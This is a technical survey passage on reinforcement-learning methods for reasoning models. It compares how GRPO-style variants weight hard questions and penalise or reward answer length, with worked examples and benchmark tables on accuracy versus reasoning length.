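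On first attempts, A-GRAE scored 78.3% on MATH, compared with 76.5% for GRPO and 77.8% for GRPO-LEAD, whose weights follow a fixed formula. On AIME 2025, they scored 11.3%, 10.3% and 11.0%, respectively. A-GRAE's schedule thus beat the fixed formula by at most half a point on these tests. Zhou and colleagues also found little benefit from ordering MATH by its labelled levels, which raised GRPO's average from 39.1% to 39.3%. A schedule that follows the model's own success rate could do better than one based on labels, but there is still little evidence that it does.

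A-GRAE has a second part, which reduces the advantages of correct responses while the average reward is low. Yu and colleagues found that dividing these advantages by ten increased the share of problems solved within many attempts but could make training unstable, so they apply the reduction only early in training. A-GRAE's largest gain was from 46.7% to 56.7% of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts, which is only three more problems on a 30-question exam. The reduction probably accounts for most of this gain. W-REINFORCE, an existing method that gives correct answers less weight throughout training, also reached 56.7%.

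DA3PO does the reverse by doubling the advantages of correct responses, yet it also increased the share of problems solved within several attempts. The most likely explanation for both results is that DA3PO strengthens correct responses only on questions where they are rare, while most correct responses come from easier questions. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) proposes a rule that could implement either approach. One setting determines the success rate at which correct responses get the most total weight, and another does the same for wrong responses.

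### When a lone success is misleading

The case for giving hard questions more weight assumes that a rare success contains something worth learning, but it may be a lucky guess. If the model can't solve a question but has a 5% chance of guessing its answer, exactly one of eight responses will be marked correct 28% of the time. That guess gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO and +4.00 under DGPO's balanced normaliser, before any extra weight for difficulty. *FAPO* found flawed reasoning in many correct responses, which makes this a realistic concern.

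In the 128-response check by Yang and colleagues, 61 of the 100 questions with one success in eight had a success rate of at least one in eight. Most of the lone successes were therefore repeatable, which is somewhat reassuring because a guess from a wide range of possible answers would rarely be right repeatedly. A model can still guess repeatedly from a few plausible options, or reach the right number by the same faulty argument each time. Guessing is a particular problem with multiple-choice questions, since a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time.

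An error in the answer key is worse, because it makes a question look hard. Correct responses are marked wrong, and the only responses marked right are mistakes that happen to match the key. A rule that favours hard questions then gives these faulty questions more weight. Suppose 2% of keys are wrong, and that exactly one of eight responses matches the key on a fifth of those questions and on a twentieth of the sound ones. Questions with wrong keys would then make up 7.5% of the groups with a single match, nearly four times their share of the data.

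Yang and colleagues tested how incorrect rewards affect HA-DW by flipping the rewards on a random subset of hard questions during training. GRPO's average fell from 46.5% to 43.5% and HA-DW's fell from 48.7% to 44.1%, so HA-DW's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

The experiment shows that the benefit of HA-DW depends heavily on accurate rewards for hard questions. It tests the effect of wrong reference answers less directly. If flipping reverses every reward in a group, one success in eight responses becomes seven, and HA-DW treats the question as easy, whereas a wrong reference answer would leave it looking hard. A closer test would replace some reference answers with common mistakes.

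### The noise that large weights add

Even if a group's only correct response is sound, it is still a single sample. In a group of eight, that response carries half of the question's total weight, whereas each correct response in an even split carries an eighth. DGPO gives a question with one correct response in eight 1.2 times the total weight of an evenly split one, but the sum of its squared advantages is 3.3 times as large. A few responses therefore account for more of the batch's random variation.

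Moderate weights have done better than large ones in the experiments that varied them. For DA3PO, the average accuracy changed with the multiplier as follows, where a multiplier of 1 is plain DAPO:

| Multiplier | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

Gan and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's performance fell more at 2.5 because it produces fewer correct responses to hard questions, which fits the noise explanation. The multiplier also makes the advantages in a group add up to more than zero, so noise may not be the only cause. Yu and colleagues tested an extreme version by multiplying the advantages of all correct responses by ten. The model's answers quickly became less varied, and it solved fewer AIME 2025 and MATH problems when allowed more than 16 attempts.

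Sampling more responses per question reduces the reliance on lone successes. At a true success rate of 0.1, the chance of getting two or more correct responses is 19% in a group of eight and 49% in a group of 16. Doubling the group size also doubles the compute needed for sampling. When Yang and colleagues doubled it for Qwen3-4B-Base, plain GRPO's average rose from 46.5% to 47.0%, a smaller gain than HA-DW achieved with groups of eight.

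## Length weights that adapt to the question

ADORA gives extra weight to questions with long correct answers, while GRPO-LEAD's reward favours short ones. Several later methods instead use each question's responses to set the strength, and sometimes the direction, of the length preference. Some of these methods were first designed to fix a flaw in ordinary length penalties.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

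The usual way to shorten answers is to subtract a length penalty from the reward of each correct response before GRPO normalises the rewards. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can give a correct response a negative advantage, using an example group of six responses. Three are correct, with 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three are wrong. Without a penalty, each correct response has an advantage of +1. The penalty lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, making the group's average about 0.25. The 4,000-token response is now below average, so its advantage falls to −0.17 and training makes it less likely, even though it is correct.

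Li and colleagues tested six published reward designs on a hypothetical group of ten responses, eight of them correct. Every design gave at least one correct response a negative advantage. The worst, which compares each response with the shortest correct one found so far, gave six of the eight negative advantages. In the mildest case, the advantage was −0.02.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose the penalty is $\gamma$ per token, the success rate is $p$ and the correct responses average $\bar L$ tokens. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct response is

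$$(1-p)(1-\gamma\bar L)-\gamma(|o_i|-\bar L).$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second penalizes a response for being longer than the other correct ones. The first term shrinks as the success rate rises, so on easier questions a smaller penalty is enough to make a long correct answer's advantage negative. In the example group of eight, where three responses are correct, the penalty would have to remove 81% of the 900-token response's reward to do this. If seven were correct, with the same average length, 26% would be enough. If all eight were correct, any penalty would be enough.

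The six-response example uses a very strong penalty, which removes 80% of the longest correct response's reward. When Li and colleagues trained models with the same design, the largest coefficient they reported could remove at most 40%.

The minus sign also matters less than the gaps between advantages, because the average direction of training depends only on how the responses compare with one another. In the six-response group, the wrong responses have advantages of −0.85, and the long correct response is 0.68 above them, down from 2 without the penalty. The shortest correct response is now 1.75 above the long one, so length affects the long response's advantage more than correctness does.

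### Weighting correct answers among themselves

Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), the remedy from Li and colleagues, compares the lengths of correct responses only with each other. Each correct response gets the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\frac1n\sum_{j\ \text{correct}}e^{\ell_j/\lambda}},\qquad \ell_i=1-\frac{|o_i|}{C},$$

where $n$ is the number of correct responses and $C$ is the token limit. The weights are always positive and average 1, so length changes how the credit is shared but never turns it into a penalty. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the preference for short answers stronger. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and $\lambda=0.1$, the three correct responses in the example group get weights of 1.29, 1.11 and 0.61. The lengths of wrong responses play no part in the weights.

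DRPO builds on an earlier method, DisCO, instead of using GRPO's advantages. DisCO directly raises the average log-probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones, especially those most likely under the model.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They averaged the results over four sets of problems, from school level to AIME. For the 7B model, DRPO cut the average response from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens, and accuracy was 2.6% lower than with DisCO without length weights. An existing length penalty with a leave-one-out baseline cut responses from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. On logic puzzles, DRPO shortened the 1.5B model's responses by a third with no loss of accuracy.

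Each method's loss is measured fairly, against its own version without a length term. But the methods also differ in their underlying algorithms, so separating correct from wrong responses may not account for the whole improvement. Applying DRPO's weights to GRPO's positive advantages would have tested this directly.

DRPO uses the same $\lambda$ for every question. The 1.5B model's responses to GSM8K's school math problems shrank from 1,563 to 356 tokens while accuracy fell by 1.1%, but accuracy fell more on harder problems. Li and colleagues suggest using a larger $\lambda$ for harder questions and leave this for future work.

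*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO but adjusts the length penalty for each group of responses. It uses the largest penalty coefficient that leaves no correct response with a negative advantage. The most heavily penalised correct response then gets an advantage of zero, so training neither discourages nor reinforces it.

### DDCA: less pressure on hard questions

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, published in February, combine a comparison among correct responses with a length pressure that fades on hard questions. Their method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates one advantage for correctness and another for length:

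$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta A_i^{\text{len}}.$$

The correctness part is the response's 0-or-1 reward minus the average reward of the other responses in the group, as in RLOO. For the length part, DDCA first measures how many standard deviations a correct response lies above or below the mean length of the correct responses, $z_i$. A sigmoid curve turns this into a score between 0 and 1, which keeps one enormous response from dominating. DDCA then subtracts the average score of the other correct responses and multiplies by the success rate:

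$$A_i^{\text{len}}=\frac nG\left(s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{\substack{j\ne i\\ j\ \text{correct}}}s_j\right),\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}.$$

Wrong responses have a length advantage of zero. A lone correct response has no others to compare with, so its length can't sensibly count either. With $\beta=0.2$, the example group gives:

| | $z_i$ | Score $s_i$ | Length part | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
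| Correct, 300 tokens | −0.93 | 0.28 | −0.116 | +0.738 |
| Correct, 420 tokens | −0.46 | 0.39 | −0.058 | +0.726 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | +1.39 | 0.80 | +0.175 | +0.679 |
| Each wrong response | – | – | 0 | −0.429 |

The shortest correct response gets only 9% more credit than the longest. If all eight responses had been correct and their lengths unchanged, the correctness part would be zero and the success rate would no longer reduce the length part. The advantages would run from +0.08 for the 300-token response to −0.07 for the 900-token one. GRPO with even a tiny penalty per token would give them +1.67 and −1.57. DDCA does not divide by the standard deviation, which may protect easy questions as much as the separate comparison of correct responses does.

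DDCA does not guarantee positive advantages for correct responses. For example, when seven of eight responses are correct and $\beta=0.5$, a single very long correct response can receive a negative advantage.

#### Does the diagnosis hold?

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary length penalties fail. One is that wrong responses carry no length penalty, which dilutes the length baseline. A correct response in the example group is in effect compared with 3/8 of 540 tokens, or about 203, so even the 300-token response counts as too long. This is true, but the extra penalty is the same for every correct response to the question, so it weakens the credit for being right without changing the preference between short and long correct responses.

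Their other reason is that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones, but their own baseline suggests otherwise. They used GRPO with a linear penalty to train DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, its responses shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. Accuracy fell more on the easier GSM8K problems, as one would expect if GRPO magnifies small length differences whenever every response is correct.

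#### Results

The training set was 2,470 past competition problems, with eight responses to each. The next table shows average accuracy and token count across GSM8K, MATH500, AMC23 and AIME 2025. The distilled model is the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| | Distilled 1.5B model | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0%, 6,612 tokens | 72.5%, 4,522 tokens |
| RLOO, no length term | 68.1%, 6,061 | 72.5%, 4,182 |
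| GRPO with linear penalty | 64.6%, 4,747 | 68.3%, 2,981 |
| DDCA | 68.5%, 4,908 | 72.2%, 3,095 |

DDCA cut nearly as many tokens as the linear penalty and avoided the penalty's loss of accuracy. It removed 60% of DeepScaleR's tokens on GSM8K and 26% on AIME 2025, so the pressure to shorten responses did vary with difficulty. The reductions for the distilled model were closer, at 28% and 21%.

Peng and colleagues also removed each part of the rule in turn for the distilled model. Without the scaling by success rate, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while MATH500 barely changed. Without the separate comparison of correct responses, AIME 2025 fell only to 25.4%, and responses were longer on both tests. This suggests that the scaling matters more for accuracy, although the 4.6-point drop from removing it is little more than one AIME problem.

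Run-to-run variation may be of a similar size. Across $\beta$ values from 0.2 to 0.5, the best AIME 2025 score was 24.9%, below the 26.5% in the main results. The paper does not give the $\beta$ used for the main results, so either that value lay outside this range or repeated runs differ by more than a point.

### CANON: comparing short responses with long ones

DRPO and DDCA still assume that shorter is better among correct responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*, a paper at the ICLR conference, drop that assumption. Their method, CANON, sorts a group by length and splits it into a shorter and a longer half. It then mixes two comparisons:

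$$A_i=m\,(r_i-\bar r_{\text{other half}})+(1-m)(r_i-\bar r_{\text{own half}}).$$

With $m=1$, CANON compares each response only across the halves, and with $m=0$ only within its own half. At $m=0.5$ the formula reduces to the advantage in Dr. GRPO. In the example group, the shorter half is right two times in four and the longer half one time in four:

| | Correct, 300 and 420 tokens | Correct, 900 tokens | Wrong, 500 and 600 tokens | Wrong, 650 to 800 tokens |
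|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Across halves | +0.75 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Within halves | +0.50 | +0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The comparison across halves adds 0.125, half the gap in accuracy, to every response in the more accurate half and subtracts the same amount from every response in the other. This is equivalent to a length reward whose direction and size depend on the data. If the longer half had been more accurate, it would have favoured long responses. The comparison within halves instead gives the most credit to correct responses in the less accurate half.

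Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks and on three difficult subsets of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. They also tried splitting the responses by entropy instead of by length. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each token.

| | Mathematics | Tokens | Logic | Tokens |
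|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 55.7% | 1,522 | 26.2% | 4,896 |
| Length, across halves | 55.3% | 1,008 | 29.5% | 3,652 |
| Length, within halves | 55.3% | 2,176 | 27.4% | 4,364 |
| Entropy, across halves | 57.6% | 1,466 | 25.7% | 4,415 |
| Entropy, within halves | 54.7% | 2,959 | 29.1% | 3,101 |

Splitting responses into halves by length and comparing across the halves used 34% fewer tokens in mathematics and lowered the score by 0.4 points. CANON scored best in mathematics when it used entropy rather than length, and Chen, Li and colleagues state that changes in length did not improve performance. A schedule that moved from the first length comparison to the second scored 55.6% in mathematics, again no better than Dr. GRPO.

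With entropy, comparing across halves helped in mathematics, while comparing within halves helped on logic, most of all on the largest puzzles, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 20.3%. With length, both comparisons improved the logic score, although they push length in opposite directions. The direction of length seems unlikely to explain both gains, and the training problems were all mathematical, so some of the difference may be chance.

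Chen, Li and colleagues ran a control that the ADORA experiments lack, in which they split the responses at random. Accuracy stayed at 55.7% and the average length at 1,557 tokens, so the token savings came from grouping by length rather than from comparing two halves.

A variant for developers who do want shorter answers multiplies the rewards of the longer half of responses by slightly less than 1 when comparing the two halves. With a factor of 0.96 and a training limit of 3,072 tokens, responses averaged 822 tokens and accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 1,115 tokens and 56.6% for Dr. GRPO. The factor was also easier to tune than an additive penalty, where raising the coefficient from 0.004 to 0.005 cut accuracy from 54.8% to 22.5%.

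### CARE: a length reward that can point either way

In *To Think or Not to Think* (September 2026), He, Zhou and colleagues use the same split into halves but keep only the sign of the difference. They first sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models. Accuracy depended clearly on length only for questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those, it peaked near the average length of the correct responses and fell on either side. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because accuracy can't vary much on questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. But the finding still undercuts the common assumption that the hardest questions gain most from longer reasoning.

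Their method, CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation), sets a direction $d$ for each question. It is +1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they tie. The reward is then

$$r_i=y_i+d\,\frac{|o_i|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $L_{\max}$ is the token limit. GRPO normalises this reward as usual. In the example group $d$ is −1. With the paper's limit of 6,144 tokens, the 300-token correct response gets an advantage of +1.37 and the 900-token one +1.17, instead of +1.29 each.

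When every response is correct, both halves are equally accurate and the length term disappears. CARE thus avoids the magnified length pressure that ordinary penalties create on easy questions. It can still give a long correct response a negative advantage if most of the shorter ones are also correct and the long one is close to the limit.

He, Zhou and colleagues trained the models on MATH with 16 responses per question and tested them on MATH500 and the AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026 competitions. The first gain in the table comes from the paper's main results. The second, from an appendix, is the average over three further rounds of testing with different random seeds.

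| | GRPO | CARE | Gain | Gain in repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens | +1.0 | +0.6 |

The repeated tests are more reliable, and they show a modest gain in accuracy with 8% to 11% fewer tokens. They capture only the random variation from sampling answers, so training each model again could change the results further.

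### How much can a handful of responses reveal?

CANON and CARE both use a single group to estimate whether length helps on a question. In the example group, the shorter half has two correct responses and the longer half has one. If the 420-token response had been wrong, the halves would have tied and there would have been no preference for short answers.

CARE is especially sensitive to such accidents because it treats a lead of one success the same as a lead of eight. An odd number of successes can't split evenly, so CARE then always favors either longer or shorter answers, even if length is irrelevant. If a question has only one correct response, that response alone determines which length training rewards.

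A simple calculation, which is not in either paper, roughly estimates the error rates. It treats the results in the two halves as independent and computes how often the half with the higher true accuracy also has the higher observed accuracy.

| True accuracy of the halves | Responses | Right direction | Tie | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 8 | 59% | 23% | 17% |
| 60% and 40% | 16 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
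| 55% and 45% | 8 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| 55% and 45% | 16 | 56% | 18% | 26% |

With 16 responses per question, CARE would choose the wrong direction on one question in seven even if length had a large, 20-point effect. If length had no effect and the model solved the question half the time, CARE would still choose a direction in 80% of groups of 16.

He, Zhou and colleagues tested how stable the direction was by drawing smaller samples from each group of 16 responses. When the full group showed a direction, samples of four matched it about 51% of the time, samples of eight 74% to 75%, and samples of twelve about 88%. They also report much higher agreement, above 92% for samples of eight, but that figure includes the many questions on which the full group showed no direction.

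These figures probably overstate the reliability, since the smaller samples are part of the group they are compared with. Even with no real effect, a random half of a sample would agree in sign with the whole 75% of the time if the score were continuous. Right-or-wrong scores can tie, so the 75% is not strictly comparable with these figures. Comparing two separate groups of 16 for the same question would be a cleaner test.

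Estimating a best length requires even more from the data than estimating only a direction. Hu and colleagues calculate it from the means and variances of all the response lengths and of the correct ones, assuming both are normally distributed, which they admit is highly idealised. They adopted this formula because the shortest correct response may be a fluke and so a poor target. In the example group, however, the correct lengths vary more than the lengths as a whole, so the formula has no peak and falls back on the shortest response, at 300 tokens, which is the target they wanted to avoid.

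These methods can be useful despite frequent errors, because wrong directions on different questions can cancel out, while a real tendency adds up over thousands of questions. Trusting large gaps more than small ones, as CANON does, should still help. He, Zhou and colleagues tried this by multiplying CARE's length term by the size of the gap, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three models. But the change also weakens the length term overall, and halving the term had a similar effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether the size of the gap is informative.

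### LSPO: choosing questions by length

A group's average response length is much easier to measure than the effect of length on accuracy. Of the two, Length-aware Sampling for Policy Optimization (LSPO; Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, October 2025) uses only the average, which helps determine which questions to train on. LSPO first discards questions whose responses are all right or all wrong, then ranks the rest by average length and keeps the shortest 30% and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles. The trainer samples more questions until the batch is full, and any GRPO-like algorithm can then train on that batch.

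Chen, Koenig and Dilkina reason that short responses show confidence, while long ones mark questions on which the model is working hard and has the most to gain. They drop the longest 5% because keeping them made results worse. LSPO in effect gives each question a weight of 1 or 0. Unlike ADORA's length test, it doesn't consider which responses were correct.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base for 24 hours with each of three algorithms, and measured average accuracy on AIME 2025, OlympiadBench and Minerva, a set of quantitative problems:

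| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without / with LSPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, without / with LSPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% / 38.7% | 38.2% / 39.3% |
| DAPO | 37.9% / 38.6% | 37.4% / 38.3% |
| GSPO | 38.5% / 39.2% | 37.2% / 39.6% |

LSPO scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Discarding 40% of the usable questions increased the sampling needed by about 60%, but every run had the same 24-hour limit, so the gains already account for the extra sampling.

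The choice of length percentiles is harder to defend. With DAPO on the 7B model, training without a length filter gave 37.9%. Keeping the middle 60% of questions by length gave 37.3%, the shortest 60% gave 37.7%, and the longest 60% gave 37.6%. Keeping the shortest 30% plus the band from the 60th to the 90th percentile gave 37.8%. Moving that band up by five percentiles gave LSPO's 38.6%. This shift changes few of the selected questions, but the 0.8-point gain is larger than LSPO's 0.7-point advantage over DAPO in this setting. Either the useful questions lie in a very narrow range of lengths, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

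## Accuracy when training makes answers longer or shorter

LSPO and the other adaptive methods change several things at once, so their scores are poor evidence of how accuracy depends on length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota ran a cleaner test in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* by training the same model repeatedly and varying only the pressure on length. They found that accuracy usually peaks at an intermediate length.

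### Training the same models to different lengths

Nohara and colleagues used DAPO-17k to train Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 16 responses per question and a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. For the distilled model, they compared sequence averaging and token averaging, which have no length penalty, with DRPO and two reward penalties that favour short answers. They ran DRPO and both reward penalties at several strengths.

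One of the penalties, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), replaces the usual reward with

$$r_i = y_i-\beta\,|o_i|\max\left(p,\tfrac1G\right),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The cost of each token rises with the success rate $p$, so ALP presses hardest on easy questions. With $\beta=0$ it reduces to token averaging. Raising $\beta$ therefore produces a series of models that differ only in how strongly training pushed them towards short answers. For the two Qwen3 models, Nohara and colleagues trained only this series.

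On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP scored 24.7% and used about 6,600 tokens per answer. With token averaging and no penalty, it scored 19.5% and used more than 12,000 tokens per answer. Each model answered all 30 problems 64 times, so random sampling gives each score a standard error of at most about one point. But each setting was trained only once, and 24.7% is the best of several ALP results, so it slightly overstates ALP's accuracy.

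A peak that recurs is better evidence than any single difference in accuracy. The distilled model was most accurate at an intermediate length on all four mathematics tests, and its accuracy levelled off or fell at greater lengths under all three penalties. Nohara and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained it to write code.

One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, for which token averaging without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP score. Another was AIME 2025, where accuracy kept rising with length over the whole range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B one. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems are hard enough for accuracy to peak beyond the lengths the models reached. The same 4B models did best with medium answers on AIME 2024 and with long answers on AIME 2025, so a model's best answer length depends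 on the test.

Short answers are quicker to generate, so a model trained to be brief gets through more training steps in the same time. When Nohara and colleagues trained the distilled model for 576 GPU-hours in every setting, the models with strong penalties still did worse, so too little training does not explain their low scores.

In the other check, Nohara and colleagues raised the limit on test answers from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and accuracy still declined at long lengths. They conclude that truncation is not the main cause of the decline. But most of the answers that ran past 32,000 tokens also ran past 64,000, so they failed under either limit. The check rules out a slightly tight limit as the main cause, but answers that never end could still account for part of the decline.

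### Better common answers, more scattered ones

Nohara and colleagues explain the peak by looking at how a model's answers to one problem are distributed. The mode is the answer that the model gives most often. *Mode accuracy* is the share of problems whose mode is correct, and *mode leakage* is the average share of responses that give any other answer. For example, suppose two models each answer two problems ten times:

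| | Model with shorter answers | Model with longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 6 correct, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem 2 | 3 correct, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 other | 4 correct, 6 different wrong answers |
| Accuracy of single responses | 60% | 50% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 50% |

The model with longer answers has the right mode on both problems, but a single response from it is less likely to be right. Similarly, the trained models' mode accuracy kept rising with length in settings where single-response accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall, and leakage rose among the longest answers. In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues examined most closely, leakage was also high among the shortest answers, where the models did not yet have a dominant answer.

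Part of this explanation is true by arithmetic. The gap between mode accuracy and single-response accuracy equals the scatter on problems where the mode is right, minus the correct responses on problems where the mode is wrong. If the gap widens, the scatter must grow or those correct responses must become rarer. The continued rise in mode accuracy is more informative, because it suggests that longer reasoning does bring the model closer to the right answer, though it doesn't explain why single responses then miss that answer more often.

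Mode accuracy is the accuracy of a majority vote, so a developer who can sample many responses and take the most common answer may prefer a model with longer answers than a developer who needs a single response would. These votes take a lot of compute, though. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, each response from the longest setting used nearly twice as many tokens as one from the best setting.

### Comparing questions, responses and models

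Claims about length often mix up comparisons between questions, between responses to one question and between trained models. These can give opposite results.

Models give longer answers to harder questions and make more mistakes on them. Pooling responses across questions can therefore make length look harmful even when it isn't. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that checks claims against documents. The model was most accurate when its explanations were of medium length, but the paper warns that length is not the cause, because harder cases tend to have longer explanations.

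Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, also pooled questions. They sampled three responses to each of 150 MATH500 problems from four models and sorted each model's responses into tenths by length:

| | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
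| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 84.4% |

Length mattered much less for QwQ and Qwen3. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was as accurate in the longest tenth of its responses as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was in its shortest tenth. Zhai and colleagues think the two DeepSeek models write unusually long responses when they have trouble solving a problem, while QwQ and Qwen3 write long responses by default. Each tenth contains only 45 responses, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

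The token limit could explain some of the contrast. Zhai and colleagues give a limit of 8,192 tokens, and a response that reaches it before answering counts as wrong. The longest tenth of responses averaged about 4,500 and 4,700 words for the DeepSeek models, which may be close to that limit in mathematical text. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth averaged 8,898 words, which is too long to fit in 8,192 tokens, so that model can't have had the same limit.

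Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. In *Re2*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC23 and from DeepScaleR-1.5B on AIME 2025. Longer responses were correct less often, both within single problems and across each test.

To find out why, they cut wrong responses off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from that point. The more of the wrong response the model started from, the further its accuracy fell below what it achieved from scratch. For most wrong responses, the first 20% was enough to cause a marked drop. An early mistake can therefore make a response both long and likely to fail, and a length penalty wouldn't undo the mistake. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead trained models to abandon a bad attempt and start again, which raised the frequency of restarts from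 0.5% to over 30%.

A model's longer answers can be less accurate than its shorter ones even when training increases both answer length and accuracy. R1-Zero's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones both before and after training, yet both kinds grew about eightfold in length while the model became far more accurate.

Training can improve a model while making its responses shorter. In *LORE*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether products on a shopping site match a customer's search. As its judgements improved, its responses became shorter, then levelled off in length. The researchers point out that mathematics and programming usually need more written steps than this task does.

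ADORA's length test compares the longest correct response to a question with the average wrong response to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't confound it. But Ren and colleagues assume that a long correct response usually reflects extended deliberation, while the results in *Re2* suggest that length often reflects an early mistake. A long correct response might show the model recovering from such a mistake, which could be worth learning, or it might be aimless work that happened to end well. Comparing one model's responses can't show whether reinforcing the long correct ones leads to a better model, which has to be tested on trained models.

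### Reasoning past the answer

Overthinking is one way extra length can lower accuracy. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey its common forms in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. A model may propose many approaches without following any of them far enough, answer a trivial question with tens or even hundreds of times as much text as a non-reasoning model, or fail to detect that it has already reached the answer. Some studies in the survey find that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is correct, but that the model uses this information poorly when deciding to stop.

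*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures the accuracy lost to overthinking by comparing ordinary responses with an ideal version that stops each one at the first point where its answer is right. The ideal version scores higher because models often reach the correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. This would help explain why a model's answers vary even when its most common answer is correct. However, choosing the stopping point requires the answer key, and the ideal version counts an early guess as correct even if the model had good reason to doubt it. Since Kang and colleagues found that rechecking seldom changes the answer, overthinking probably wastes tokens much more often than it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

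Zhai and colleagues measured the waste by stopping correct responses early, making the model answer immediately, and finding the earliest stopping point at which its answer was right. Between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that point, depending on the model and test. For QwQ and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the first step was enough in more than half of the correct responses. Even on the hardest MATH500 problems, the average share of steps after that point ranged from 46% to 85% across the four models.

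These figures overstate how much a developer could safely remove. The measure uses the earliest stopping point at which the model happens to answer correctly, and a response with 60 steps has 60 chances to produce one. The measure also covers only responses that ended up right, which a developer can't identify in advance without the answer key.

Zhai and colleagues argue that rewards that ignore length make overthinking inevitable. In their mathematical model, each attempted step makes progress with probability $p$, and an answer is correct once $K$ attempts have succeeded. More attempts can therefore only help, and Zhai and colleagues prove that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal.

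The proof leaves out cases where the model reaches a correct answer, continues reasoning and ends with a wrong one. It also requires that the model can't detect when it has made enough progress. If it could, stopping at the $K$th success would always give the right answer and take only $K/p$ attempts on average. A reward that ignores length does not favour short responses, but it does not make endless reasoning the only optimal behaviour.

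### When training rewards length

The danger of rewarding length directly is easier to demonstrate. He, Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with the reward

$$r_i=y_i+\frac{|o_i|}{L_{\max}}, \qquad L_{\max}=6{,}144.$$

Under this rule, a wrong response that fills the token limit receives 1.00, almost as much as a correct response of 300 tokens, which receives 1.05.

Responses soon grew to near the length limit, and many ran out of room before reaching an answer. The share that reached one fell to about 35% for the 1.7B model and 40% for the 8B model. Accuracy among those responses hardly changed, so the extra tokens brought no visible improvement in reasoning.

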